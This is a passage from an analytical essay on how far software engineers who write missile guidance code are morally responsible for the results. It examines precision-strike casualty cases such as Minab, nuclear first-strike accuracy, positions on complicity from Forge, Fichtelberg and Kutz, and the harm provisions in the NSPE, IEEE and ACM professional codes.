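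In July 2016 American forces bombed three "staging areas" near Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where farming families were sheltering from the battle, killing more than 120 villagers. A year earlier, Dutch aircraft had bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, after planners reworked the attack until their computer model predicted no civilian deaths. The factory's explosives then blew up and killed as many as 70 people. More accurate guidance would not have saved either group. According to Defense Daily, analysts complained in 2018 that the military had never calibrated its casualty estimates against the results of real strikes.

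Some of the deaths support the engineers' argument that more accurate weapons spare civilians. In Mosul in 2016, a bomb meant for one car hit three cars and killed three civilians, partly because the officer in charge was saving his more precise weapons for other strikes.

Civilian deaths also depend heavily on where the bombs fall. *Death in the City* (2018), by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, describes how the campaign against Islamic State took a heavy civilian toll in cities such as Raqqa despite extensive use of guided weapons. Airwars later compared Israeli strikes in Syria with those in Gaza and found stark differences in civilian deaths. Its director, Chris Woods, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), attributed the differences mainly to the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. The comparison is useful because the same air force carried out both campaigns,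 although their targets also differed.

### Minab, Gaza and Ukraine

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. AP (2026) reports that Airwars spent months checking public information and identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Amnesty International concluded that the missile was probably a Tomahawk, a guided cruise missile that only American forces use in this war.

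The missile seems to have hit the building it was aimed at. Experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected their report and has not accepted responsibility for the attack. But The New York Times (2026) had already reported that, according to the preliminary findings of the military's own investigation, officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base but was fenced off from it more than ten years before the strike.

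The US had information that could have saved the children. A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this never reached the people choosing targets. A former Pentagon official said that staff cuts had stopped his office from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the targeting software contained warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials bypassed them to save time. In September Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unpublished review. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), lists late updates to satellite images and too much trust in artificial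 intelligence among the review's findings.

A less accurate missile aimed at those coordinates might have missed the school. But the school shared a walled compound with a military base, so an inaccurate missile aimed at the base could easily have hit the children too. Destroying the base while sparing the children required both an accurate weapon and an up-to-date map.

Evidence from Gaza is harder to interpret. In December 2023 CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that Israel had used 29,000 air-to-ground munitions there since October, 40 to 45 per cent of them unguided. Gaza is one of the most crowded places in the world, so guidance kits for those roughly 12,000 bombs would probably have saved some people. But thousands of civilians died even though more than half of the munitions were guided. Without a record of what each bomb was aimed at and what it hit, nobody can say how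 many died because a bomb missed.

A government can also use accuracy to hurt civilians on purpose. *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, an article on the political science blog *The Loop*, describes Russian strikes on Ukraine's power grid. A missile destroys a substation and leaves the blocks of flats around it standing, but without heat, light or water. The article argues that restraint comes from political systems, not from precision. Its examples are mostly autocracies, however, and at Minab the attacker was a democracy whose own staff had warned about the data.

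### Whether accuracy makes attacks more common

Even if accurate weapons kill fewer civilians per strike, they may tempt governments to make more strikes. The total depends on both:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes that kill four civilians each, or 400 in all. A more accurate weapon cuts the deaths to two per strike. But the government now approves 300 strikes, many of them in streets where it would never have used the old weapon, and the total rises to 600.

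Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who has studied the military's civilian casualties, thinks this is what happened. He told Khan that the military used its new capabilities "so we can make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", rather than to reduce the risk to civilians. The 2003 leadership strikes fit his description, because the United States probably would not have dropped 84 unguided bombs on a Baghdad neighbourhood to kill one man.

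Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, note that President Obama authorised drone strikes outside declared war zones at ten times the rate of his predecessor, or one every 5.4 days. Obama said that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy". This suggests that accurate weapons may tempt governments to strike more often, but drones also differ from older weapons in that they can watch a target for hours and put no pilot in danger. Raman and colleagues attribute the temptation mainly to the lower risk to American soldiers, which would be just as low if the missiles were inaccurate. Inaccuracy has not always held governments back, either. Germany fired V-2 missiles at London in 1944 and 1945 although they often missed by kilometres.

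It is also unclear what a government would have done without the drones. If it would have sent bombers, the drones may have saved lives, but if it would have done nothing, every civilian they killed is an extra death.

The same study found that a stricter rule for approving strikes can greatly reduce civilian deaths. Early American policy required only reasonable certainty about a target and allowed for some civilian deaths. About two years before Obama announced the change in May 2013, his officials began to demand near certainty that no civilian would die. The researchers compared civilian deaths in Pakistan shortly before and after the change and estimated that it prevented 12 deaths a month, or two per strike, and about 320 in all. The estimate assumes that nothing else important changed at the same time, and the researchers had to infer the starting date partly from interviews. Officials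 could follow the new rule without better missiles, by turning down strikes they would previously have approved.

Death counts also leave out some of the harm that frequent strikes do. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* used mobile phone records to follow people near 74 drone strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012. About 5 per cent of them, some 4,500 people, fled within a day.

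### Nuclear missiles and the first strike

Making a nuclear missile more accurate does little to protect people who live near its target, because the warhead destroys their neighbourhood anyway. Accuracy matters mainly against targets that can survive a near miss, especially the underground concrete silos where countries keep their missiles.

If a warhead has to land within 200 m of a silo to destroy it, the formula gives it a 2.7 per cent chance with a CEP of 1,000 m and a 94 per cent chance with a CEP of 100 m, the same as for the inaccurate and accurate bombs. A country that aims one warhead at each of its rival's 1,000 silos would therefore destroy about 27 in the first case and about 940 in the second. One missile can carry several warheads, so the attacker might need only 100 missiles with ten warheads each, and would still have the rest of its arsenal to threaten the survivors.

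Halving a missile's miss distance improves its chance of destroying a silo as much as making its warhead eight times as powerful, because of the same cube-root rule that allows a conventional bomb to be smaller. Accuracy can therefore make a disarming first strike thinkable for a country whose missiles had been useful only for retaliation. Its rival may prepare to launch at the first warning, before its silos are hit, and the warning may be false. Submarines that nobody can find reduce this danger, as they reduce the danger from missile shields, but they don't remove the pressure to launch land-based missiles quickly.

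The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many of the people who built missile guidance systems for his history of them, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He argued that missiles did not become more accurate simply because technology improves. The US Air Force pushed for accuracy because it wanted to destroy Soviet forces. The navy at first designed Polaris to retaliate against cities, where a miss of a kilometre or more hardly mattered. Airlines used related navigation instruments but cared more about reliability and cost, so their engineers improved those instead. If MacKenzie is right, engineers and their customers chose to make missiles more accurate and could have chosen otherwise.

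MacKenzie also recorded doubts about whether the missiles were as accurate as their makers believed. Test flights crossed the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, where small errors in the map of Earth's gravity might have pushed them all off course in the same direction. A CEP can omit such an error. *Sequential tests for circular probable error* (Haggstrom, 1979) measures the CEP from the centre of the cluster of impacts, which may be some way from the target. A planner who worried about such an error would have been less willing to risk a first strike.

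Supporters of accurate missiles also had a moral argument. James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, wanted a president to have options other than destroying Soviet cities. Aiming at silos fits the rules of war better than aiming at millions of civilians, and accurate missiles can carry smaller warheads. But destroying a silo requires an explosion at or near the ground, which produces a lot of radioactive fallout. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces alone could kill up to 20 million people.

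Robert Aldridge had to decide what he thought of such weapons while he was designing them. He worked for Lockheed in California for 16 years, on the submarine missiles Polaris, Poseidon and Trident. He had accepted the early work because he believed that missiles aimed at cities would deter a nuclear war. By the early 1970s he was leading a group that designed a manoeuvring warhead for Trident. The navy wanted the manoeuvres to dodge interceptors, but Aldridge saw that the same technique could eventually steer a warhead onto a silo. He took the growing interest in accuracy as a sign that the United States was moving from retaliation towards the ability to strike first. In 1973 he resigned, and he later set out his reasons in a book called *First Strike!*

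Aldridge had judged the purpose of the work from its requirements, and he was right that they were leading to a missile that could threaten silos. The version of Trident that entered service in 1990 was accurate enough to do so. His evidence gave less support to the claim that the government intended to attack first, if that is what he meant, since it might also want such a missile to threaten weapons that the Soviet Union had held in reserve. In a crisis, however, a rival has to plan for what the missile can do, whatever the government intends.

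### When the defence holds

The defence that accurate weapons spare civilians is strongest for an engineer whose weapon replaces a cruder one that an army would otherwise keep using against the same targets. A guidance kit for unguided bombs is the clearest case. Even then, the defence holds only if the army has up-to-date information about what is at the aim point and who is nearby, and uses the extra accuracy to drop fewer or smaller bombs rather than to attack places it previously avoided because they were too crowded.

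Before taking the job, an engineer can look for evidence of how the customer will use the accuracy. A customer who asks for a smaller warhead as well as better guidance is probably trying to limit the damage. If he asks only for the ability to strike in dense cities, she should expect more strikes there. She can find out whether he investigates civilian deaths and publishes the results, and whether he is adding or cutting staff who check targets. The argument that accuracy spares civilians fails if the customer wants to harm them, because accuracy then helps him do it.

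The case is harder to judge when an aggressor takes care to spare civilians, because better guidance may reduce the deaths in each strike while also helping him win a war he had no right to start. For nuclear missiles, the defence that accuracy spares civilians holds only if both sides avoid cities, keep their warheads small and stop before the attacks spread, and an engineer can't count on any of that.

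The engineer controls only the guidance error, while the customer controls the quality of the intelligence, the rules for approving a strike and the number of strikes, and can change all of them after she delivers the code.

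## How far the author of the code is responsible for the killing

A guided missile kills only after other people have bought it, chosen a target and fired it. The engineer who wrote its guidance program may have left the job years earlier. Her work helped to cause the deaths, but so did the work of the people who mined its metal, and hardly anyone blames them. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she intended, what she knew, how close her work was to the killing and how much it contributed. Philosophers disagree mainly about how much weight each factor should have.

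### "Not my department"

The American satirist Tom Lehrer's song *Wernher von Braun* is about the engineer who built the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany and later worked on rockets for the United States. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lehrer, Tom* lists it among his songs for a 1964–65 television show. In the song, von Braun sends the rockets up and says that where they come down is "not my department".

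Serious defenders of this attitude usually rely on three premises: a tool does nothing until someone uses it, the user freely chooses whether to do good or harm with it, and whoever freely chooses to do harm bears all the responsibility, leaving none for the toolmaker. Berkun comes close to this in *Designers, Morality and the AK-47* when he points out that people can use even a spreadsheet or a calendar for evil, and concludes that "User intent trumps designer intent." The philosopher Deborah Johnson describes a related view, which she calls "guns for hire", that engineers should sell their skills to anyone willing to pay, presumably within the law.

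The defence works well for a library of Kalman filters that anyone can download. Its weak point is the third premise, because one person's blame does not shrink when someone else is also to blame. If a shopkeeper sells a ladder to a man who says he needs it to burgle the house next door, the burglar is fully to blame for the burglary and the shopkeeper is still partly to blame for helping.

The neutrality defence is harder to sustain when software has lethal requirements. Suppose a customer wants a missile that destroys a moving vehicle in at least nine out of ten attempts. The engineer simulates hundreds of attacks, counts the misses, and changes the program until it meets the requirement. The user will still decide which vehicle to attack and whether to attack at all. But the customer chose the program's purpose, destroying vehicles, before the engineer began, and the engineer spent a year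 making the program achieve it.

The engineer can reply that a lethal program may stop an invasion, so writing one isn't necessarily wrong. That is a good reply, but she is now arguing that some killing is justified, and no longer that the software is neutral. Whether she is right depends on who is killing whom and why.

Publishing the code can make the neutrality defence look stronger than it is. *Open Source and the Lehrer-von Braun defence* describes a hypothetical programmer who gives away a gyroscope library, which somebody then uses in a cruise missile, with no contract or payment connecting the two people. It argues that refusing to judge how people use one's work is itself an ethical stance. That is true, but it doesn't show that the programmer is to blame for the missile, since even a careful programmer might have published the same library.

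Ryberg (2003), in *Ethics and Military Research*, examined several arguments that scientists bear little or no responsibility for the military use of their work and found none convincing. According to Hollander (2017), in *Military & Defense Research Subject Aid*, Ryberg also found the links between scientists' responsibility and other people's use of their results complex. Most of the other positions are attempts to work out those links.

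### Forge's case against designing any weapon

John Forge, the philosopher whose definition of dual use leaves out weapons, thinks that nobody should design weapons. His view became stricter over time. *The Morality of weapons research* (2004) argued that engineers have a duty not to provide the means to harm, but did not make it absolute. *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) still allowed weapons research by people whose country faced an immediate threat of aggression. Forge suggested that they keep the patents, license them to the state until the danger had passed, and have the remaining weapons destroyed, though he accepted that this might sound utopian. Forge (2014) rejects defence and deterrence as justifications for weapons research.

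The argument has four premises:

1. It is wrong to harm people unless this prevents at least as much harm as it causes.
2. It is wrong to knowingly give others the means to harm, unless the same condition holds.
3. Weapons are means to harm, because that is what their designers make them to do.
4. A weapons designer can't have good reason to believe that the condition holds, because her design will outlast the situation she made it for and she can't know who will use it later.

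The argument doesn't assume pacifism. Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, discuss the Soviet T-34 tank, which Forge thinks the Soviet Union was clearly right to build for its war against Nazi Germany. But Soviet forces later used other tanks of the same design to put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. A design can be used again decades later, after the original tanks have rusted. Similarly, the physicist Leo Szilard pressed for an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. By the time the bombs were ready, it was clear that Germany had no such programme, and the United States dropped them on Japanese cities.

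Forge holds weapons designers responsible for supplying a means of killing, but for particular killings only if they had reason to expect that their weapon would be used in that conflict. He therefore doesn't blame Paul Mauser, who designed a rifle in 1898, for the massacres that German squads later carried out with it in the Soviet Union. But he calls Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47, responsible for its use against protesters in East Germany, although he says that Kalashnikov couldn't have foreseen it. The two judgements seem inconsistent, unless Kalashnikov is responsible only for supplying the means.

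Jai Galliott, a specialist in military ethics at the University of New South Wales, objects that cars kill people too, and nobody concludes that designing cars is wrong. Forge can answer that a designer is always responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, which is what she designs it to do. Killing is the primary purpose of a rifle but not of a lorry, even if a terrorist drives the lorry into a crowd.

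The right of defence is a much more serious problem for Forge. A country needs weapons to defend itself, and somebody has to design them. Forge thinks the factories that made the T-34 were justified, yet his argument implies that the people who designed the tank acted wrongly. A country under attack would then have the new weapons it is entitled to use only because some of its engineers had acted wrongly.

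Forge replies that if everyone stopped designing weapons, there would be no new ones to defend against. That doesn't help people whose enemy hasn't stopped. He also holds that morality forbids harming people but doesn't require anyone to prevent harm. On this view, an engineer does nothing wrong if she refuses to work on an interceptor that would have saved a town. Even if he is right, this shows only that she may refuse, and he still needs the fourth premise to show that she must.

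That premise cuts both ways. A designer can't know that an aggressor will one day use her work, but she can't know that a country under attack won't. Suppose she estimates that a guidance program for an interceptor will save 500 lives over the next ten years. She also sees a 10 per cent chance that an aggressor will obtain it and use it to protect an attack that kills 2,000 people:

expected net benefit = 500 − (0.10 × 2,000) = 300 lives saved

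Forge would probably object that she has made up the 10 per cent, and that anyone who supplies the means to harm needs a better justification than a guess. A rough estimate may be enough if harm and its prevention count equally, but if harm needs a special justification, a large uncertainty about the future counts against designing the weapon. Still, most people would find it odd to ignore 500 probable deaths because the harm on the other side is hard to estimate.

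The premise about lasting designs also suits rifles better than guidance programs. Manufacturers in at least ten countries have made Kalashnikovs, but a finished guidance program is of little use without the missile it was written for. The underlying method, such as proportional navigation, does last, and anyone can now learn it from a textbook. Forge's argument is therefore more convincing against an engineer who invents a new way of guiding missiles than against one who adapts a familiar method to a particular interceptor.

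### Fichtelberg's rules for arms engineers

Fichtelberg (2006) takes a position between Forge and the neutrality defence. He argues that just-war theory binds people because they take part in war, not because they wear a uniform. Arms engineers take part by supplying what armies need to fight. They owe their employer loyalty, but more serious duties override this, as when an employee exposes a fraud. The rules of war therefore apply to engineers, though less directly than to soldiers. Fichtelberg calls this "second order responsibility" and compares it to the guilt of an accessory to a crime.

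For an engineer, the rules about going to war imply a duty to choose an employer carefully. Someone who knowingly sells guns to a street gang bears some responsibility for the violence, even if he never picks a victim. Likewise, an engineer should ask whether her company sells to aggressive governments or makes war more likely.

Fichtelberg applies the rules about fighting to what an engineer may design. He rules out weapons that are cruel, indiscriminate or treacherous by nature, including, in his view, chemical, biological and present-day nuclear weapons. He extends the ban to their delivery systems, comparing the designer to someone who loads a gun knowing that it will kill an innocent person. On this view, writing guidance software for Polaris was wrong. He calls napalm and landmines "morally mixed" because they have a few legitimate uses, so an engineer has to ask whether misuse is common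 enough to make her responsible. But he says the designer of a normal weapon isn't responsible if an army turns it on civilians.

The traditional rules don't blame ordinary soldiers for fighting in an unjust war, so it seems unfair to be stricter with an engineer, who is even further from the decision. Fichtelberg can answer that the engineer, unlike a conscript, chose her employer. She also usually has alternatives. In *Including Questions of Military and Defense Technology in Engineering Ethics Education*, Papadopoulos and Hable (2008) estimated from official figures that defence purchases accounted for about 20 per cent of American aerospace engineers' work in 2006, and about 9 per cent of all engineers' work. These figures leave out some defence spending, but they suggest that most engineers could find civilian jobs.

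Fichtelberg's appeal to the Nuremberg trials is weaker. He cites Gustav Krupp, an arms manufacturer charged with helping to plan a war of aggression, but Krupp was too ill to stand trial, and a later court acquitted his son and other managers of that charge. Fichtelberg also says that the Nuremberg court had some Nazis executed solely for conspiracy, but it had convicted all of those executed of war crimes or crimes against humanity. The moral argument doesn't depend on these precedents, because selling guns to a gang would be wrong even if no court had ever punished it.

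Fichtelberg's rules are hardest to apply to interceptors. He warns that even a purely defensive technology can make leaders feel invincible. Shoer, an aerospace engineer writing in 2018, argued that engineers should refuse to work on ballistic missile defence. He thought that it protected forces stationed abroad rather than people at home, that it tempted those forces to take risks, and that it didn't work. Israel's interceptors have since protected cities from Iranian missiles, so his first and last reasons don't hold everywhere, but there is still a risk that missile defence will embolden the country that has it.

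### Leaving the decision to a government

Many engineers think these judgements aren't theirs to make. They argue that a country has a right to defend itself, and that someone has to decide which wars to fight and which weapons to buy. Citizens of a democracy give that task to a government they can remove. An individual engineer has less information than the government and no authority to overrule it. They conclude that she may do the lawful work the government asks for, and that the government must answer for how it uses the result.

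Galliott holds a demanding version of this view. He thinks "we need people to be tools of the state" and that a designer may sometimes be wrong to refuse work that everyone else has approved and needs. He holds designers responsible for uses they intend or could reasonably foresee. But he thinks people with the skill to make weapons less harmful ought to use it, for example by having a weapon abort an attack when it recognises the symbol of the Red Cross. If they withdraw, he expects less scrupulous manufacturers to take over, which is a form of the replaceability argument.

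In *Defending One's Country Is Moral, Too*, the physicist Robert Adair (2001) replied to scientists who wanted young colleagues to shun military work. In 1943 he had given up a job exemption to join the army, partly for moral reasons. Machine-gun fire ended his service while he was leading a night patrol. His example suggests an argument from fairness. If other people risk their lives to defend a country, an engineer they protect has a reason to help them.

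The physicists who built the atomic bomb disagreed about how far they should defer to others on its use. According to the Online Ethics Center, Szilard argued that they had a special responsibility to give advice because they had developed the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work at Los Alamos, answered that scientists had no special knowledge of international politics and should defer to people with more experience. He nevertheless took part in the decision about using the bomb.

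An engineer can't tell whether a war is just from knowing how a missile works, but she may know better than any minister what the missile will be able to do. Robert Aldridge saw from his own work on Trident that submarine missiles were becoming able to threaten Soviet silos, which few voters were in a position to notice. It makes sense for an engineer to defer to the government on questions it understands better than she does, but not on those where she is the expert.

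The argument from citizenship has other limits. Courts don't accept superior orders as a full defence for a soldier who commits an obvious crime, and a civilian engineer can usually disobey at much less risk. A legitimate government can also start an unjust war. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) argues that states have a duty to consider whether a new military technology is worth the moral harm it would do. An engineer has less reason to trust a government that hasn't done this.

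The argument is weakest when the buyer is foreign. As Fichtelberg points out, American arms companies sell around the world. An engineer may owe something to the government she helped to elect, but she owes no civic duty to a foreign ministry just because her company signed a contract with it. Her own government may have approved the sale, but it probably acted in its own interests, and the people the weapon will endanger had no vote.

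Someone can reject blind deference without rejecting all military work. *Computing, research, and war*, by computing researchers who taught a 1987 course on the subject, argues that their power gives specialists a responsibility to examine and openly debate how the military uses their field. The researchers think some colleagues are justified in refusing military money or jobs, but they don't ask everyone to refuse.

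### What an engineer can know about later wars

An engineer usually knows the program's requirements and its first customer. She can look up which wars that customer has fought recently and who it has passed weapons on to. But she can't know who will govern the country in 20 years, or where the missile will end up. Patriot's designers, for example, had planned for it to be used against aircraft over Europe, but it was later used against Scud missiles over Saudi Arabia.

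She may still be able to predict that some buyer will misuse the weapon. Suppose that each buyer has a 3 per cent chance of starting an unjust war in any given year:

chance of at least one unjust war = 1 − 0.97^(years × buyers)

Over 30 years, the chance is about 60 per cent for one buyer and about 99 per cent for five. Real wars don't follow such a simple formula, because one often leads to another and some governments are far more dangerous than others. But an engineer who says she couldn't have foreseen any misuse of a widely exported missile is probably wrong, even if she couldn't have predicted which war it would be used in.

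Vice quotes a spokesman for the Russian Patriarch, who said that Kalashnikov had designed his rifle to defend his country and not for terrorists. That may well have been his intention, but it is little evidence of what anyone could expect of a rifle that factories would make in the tens of millions.

Similar arithmetic could make it nearly certain that some buyer will use the missile in a just war. The arithmetic therefore supports Forge's warning about misuse but not his conclusion that designing weapons is always wrong. The engineer can also use it to judge a project, since a weapon with one careful buyer and a short service life is less likely to end up in an unjust war than one her company plans to sell everywhere for decades.

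Not knowing excuses an engineer only if she made a reasonable effort to find out. Someone who avoids an easy question, as Caleb Hearth may have done with his Wi-Fi app, is responsible for what they would have learned by asking. A subcontractor who asks and gets a false or evasive reply has a better excuse. Fichtelberg leaves open how far an engineer's duty to investigate goes, but it is reasonable to expect more effort when the possible harm is greater.

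### Deaths that are intended and deaths that are foreseen

The doctrine of double effect deals with acts that have both a good and a bad result. Catholic theologians developed it from Thomas Aquinas' discussion of killing in self-defence. It permits such an act if:

- the act isn't wrong in itself;
- the person intends only the good result;
- the bad result isn't the means of achieving the good one;
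- the good result is important enough to justify the bad one.

Philosophers often illustrate the difference between intending deaths and only foreseeing them with two bomber crews. One attacks an arms factory and expects some people living nearby to die. The other bombs homes to frighten a country into surrender. Both may kill the same number of people. But if all the residents had left the day before, the first crew's plan would still work, while the second crew's would fail because it depends on killing or terrifying civilians.

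An engineer can apply the same test. An interceptor succeeds even if it destroys a missile and the debris lands in an empty field, so any injuries from debris are a side effect. A guidance program for attacking power stations to freeze a city's residents fails the test because its purpose is to make them suffer.

An anti-tank missile is a harder case. Few people would accept its designer's claim that she wants to destroy only the tank and that the crew's deaths are a side effect, because the deaths are too closely connected with what the missile is supposed to do. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on how to draw the line between intended harms and side effects. She would be more honest to argue that killing enemy soldiers in a just war is permissible, and to apply double effect only to the deaths of civilians near the target.

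The doctrine also seems to excuse every weapons engineer too easily. She may intend only to earn a salary or solve an interesting problem, and she would be paid even if the missile were never fired. One answer is that a salary isn't important enough to justify helping an aggressor kill people. Another is that, whatever her motive, she intends the program to do what its requirements say, just as a contract killer intends to kill even if he does it only for the money.

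Catholic writers also distinguish two ways of helping someone do wrong. Formal cooperation, which they never allow, means helping while sharing the wrongdoer's aim. Material cooperation means helping without sharing that aim, and it can be permissible if the helper has a good enough reason and her help is sufficiently remote from the wrong.

### Complicity when a thousand people contribute

Most missiles have many authors. Suppose that 1,000 engineers work on one and an aggressor uses it to kill 200 civilians. Dividing the deaths equally gives each engineer a share:

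200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 deaths

Dividing blame among the engineers can't be the right way to measure it, because a company could then reduce everyone's guilt by hiring more people. Asking what difference each engineer made is no better. If the missile would have worked without any particular engineer, then none of them made a difference, and by that measure nobody on the team is to blame.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz tried to solve this problem in his book *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that each crew added very little to the destruction. Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the others do, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. Each member of the team can then be accountable for all 200 deaths. This doesn't mean that each deserves as much blame as the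 commander who ordered the attack. Forge similarly says that blame comes in degrees but responsibility doesn't.

Kutz holds that a person takes part in what a group does together by intending to do their share of it. His theory therefore doesn't blame everybody, since a cleaner at the missile company probably intends to clean an office, not to help build a weapon. But it may excuse a supplier who sells parts to an aggressor, knowing exactly what the aggressor plans to do with them but not caring either way.

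Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin avoid this gap in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They hold that someone can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong without sharing its purpose. In simplified form, they measure the blame for a contribution like this:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how freely the person acted and what she knew or should have known. Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Contribution includes how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong and whether she could still reverse it. Nobody can put exact numbers on these, but the equation still shows how they affect blame. If she acted freely but had no way of knowing about the wrong, her responsibility is close to zero and so is her blame. If she knew but didn't share the aim, the first part of the equation still adds to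 her blame. If she did share it, the second part adds more, even if her help was small.

Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice overall. They discuss aid workers in the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. Some of the killers controlled these camps and took part of the aid. Leaving would have ended the workers' complicity but also their help for people who needed it. An engineer who stays on a bad project to make the weapon less dangerous to civilians can make the same argument, if she has the influence she claims.

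A contribution can be essential without being close to the killing. In the Online Ethics Center's *Weapons for Life*, an ethics teaching case, an engineer works for the only company that makes a chip crucial to a lethal defensive weapon. The chip may be many steps away from any death, but the weapon doesn't work without it. If ten companies made the same chip, her contribution would be just as far from the killing but much less essential.

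Papadopoulos and Hable describe three levels of involvement that help to judge how close an engineer is to the killing: developing weapons directly, doing basic research with military money, and doing civilian work that may have military uses. An engineer who tunes a homing program for a particular missile is therefore closer than one who studies filtering on a military grant. But closeness matters less than what the engineer knows. A researcher who knows that an aggressor is waiting for her results may deserve more blame than a missile engineer whose employer has lied to her about the customer.

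### Makers of civilian AI

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) discuss developers who never meant to work for an army, and leave out people who design weapons or other security systems. Their main claim is that developers are responsible for "reasonably foreseeable" uses of their systems, even uses they neither intended nor wanted.

A developer can be responsible for a use she didn't foresee if she reasonably could have foreseen it. Someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about what will happen. By contrast, if a machine killed a stranger whenever someone took ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, a person who had no way of knowing about it would not be to blame for the death.

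Trusilo and Danks think military use of civilian AI is easy to foresee because it has already happened. Ukraine has used commercial facial recognition to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. An ordinary camera drone with image-recognition software can find a target for another drone to attack. They also expect civilian AI to help with supplies, intelligence and propaganda, and they warn that an enemy may treat the systems of the companies that make it as military targets.

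Under one proposal, a developer can reduce or even remove her responsibility by taking three precautions. Before release, she should compare how well experts and non-experts perform with the system, to find out how much it would help an untrained person plan an attack. She should put hidden marks in the model and its output so that investigators can trace them. She should also watch for military misuse and report it through channels that governments would set up.

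But if almost every AI system has foreseeable military uses, foreseeability alone can't separate careless developers from careful ones. What the developer could have done about those uses matters more. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, but someone who has published an autopilot can't see who flies it. Trusilo and Danks also dismiss privacy concerns too quickly when they point out that companies already make money from users' data. That practice is a reason to worry about the companies, and it doesn't justify ignoring the users.

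Their test also shows only whether a developer must answer for a use, not whether the use was wrong. When a country under attack uses civilian software to find invaders, the developer may have foreseen that use and still have done nothing wrong.

### Four programs

The table applies these positions to four programmers. The first publishes a general filtering library, and the second writes a hobby autopilot that armies later put into weapons. The third writes homing code for an interceptor, and the fourth writes targeting code for a state that she knows is fighting an unjust war. The last row applies Trusilo and Danks's test beyond AI, the field for which they developed it.

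| Position | Filtering library | Hobby autopilot | Interceptor | Targeting in an unjust war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No responsibility | No responsibility | No responsibility | No responsibility |
| Forge's case against weapons research | Permissible, since it isn't a weapon | Permissible until she starts adapting it for weapons | Wrong | Wrong, and she shares responsibility for the deaths |
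| Just-war rules for engineers | Permissible | Permissible unless she knows its main use is unjust | Permissible if the buyer isn't an aggressor and the shield doesn't make war likelier | Wrong |
| Civic duty | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible, perhaps a duty | Excusable at most if she had good reason to trust a legitimate government, which she doesn't here |
| Double effect | Permissible | Permissible if the benefits outweigh the foreseen harm | Usually permissible | Wrong |
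| Complicity | Little or none | None while she couldn't know; more if she knowingly helps wrongdoers | None if the defence is just | Serious |
| Foreseeable use | Little, as she could hardly prevent misuse | Some, if she could have foreseen misuse and did nothing | Responsible, but the use may be good | Responsible for a wrongful use |

All the positions imply that the library's author is blameless, and all but neutrality imply that writing the targeting code was wrong, though supporters of civic duty might excuse an engineer whose government had convincingly misled her about the war. The neutrality defence treats all four authors alike, so it can be right only if knowingly helping a murderer is also innocent.

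In the autopilot case, the positions differ more about what the author does after the first release than about the release itself. When she released the code, she may have had no reason to expect an army to use it. Even after she learns that an aggressor is using it, fixing a general bug is different from adding a feature that the aggressor's soldiers have asked for.

The positions differ most on the interceptor, mainly because of Forge. He condemns it because its design may one day protect an aggressor, while on the other positions what matters is whom it is likely to protect and from what. His objection would be decisive if an engineer needed a guarantee against misuse before helping to defend anyone. Few people accept that standard for the factory workers who build the interceptor or the soldiers who fire it, and Forge doesn't apply it to the workers who built the T-34.

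## What professional codes and the law demand of the engineer

Philosophers are divided over interceptors, and professional codes of ethics mostly leave the engineer to decide for herself. The law is more definite, but only about whether she has committed a crime or owes somebody damages. For people who write guidance code for a lawful military programme, the answer to both questions is nearly always no.

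### How the codes define harm

The American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) tells engineers in its code to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The IEEE, an international society of electrical and electronics engineers, uses almost the same words in its code and also tells members not to injure others through false or malicious actions. Neither code mentions weapons or defines "the public". Most of an army's missiles could pass as serving the public if the term means only the people of the engineer's own country, but if it includes foreigners, the people living near the target count too.

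The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, has written much more about harm. Its 1992 code prohibited uses of computing that harm users, the general public, employees or employers, and made no exception for justifiable harm. A task force began revising the code in the 2010s and asked for comments on its drafts. According to Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics*, some people objected that the principle on harm was inconsistent with work for the military or the police, where some systems are designed to cause harm.

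The task force's second draft listed "unjustified death" as an example of harm. In the third draft, it replaced this with "unjustified physical or mental injury" and added a sentence about systems that cause harm on purpose, requiring the people responsible to make sure that the harm is ethically justified. ACM (2017) explained in a footnote that the new sentence was meant to make clear that "the Code does not prohibit working in the defense industry".

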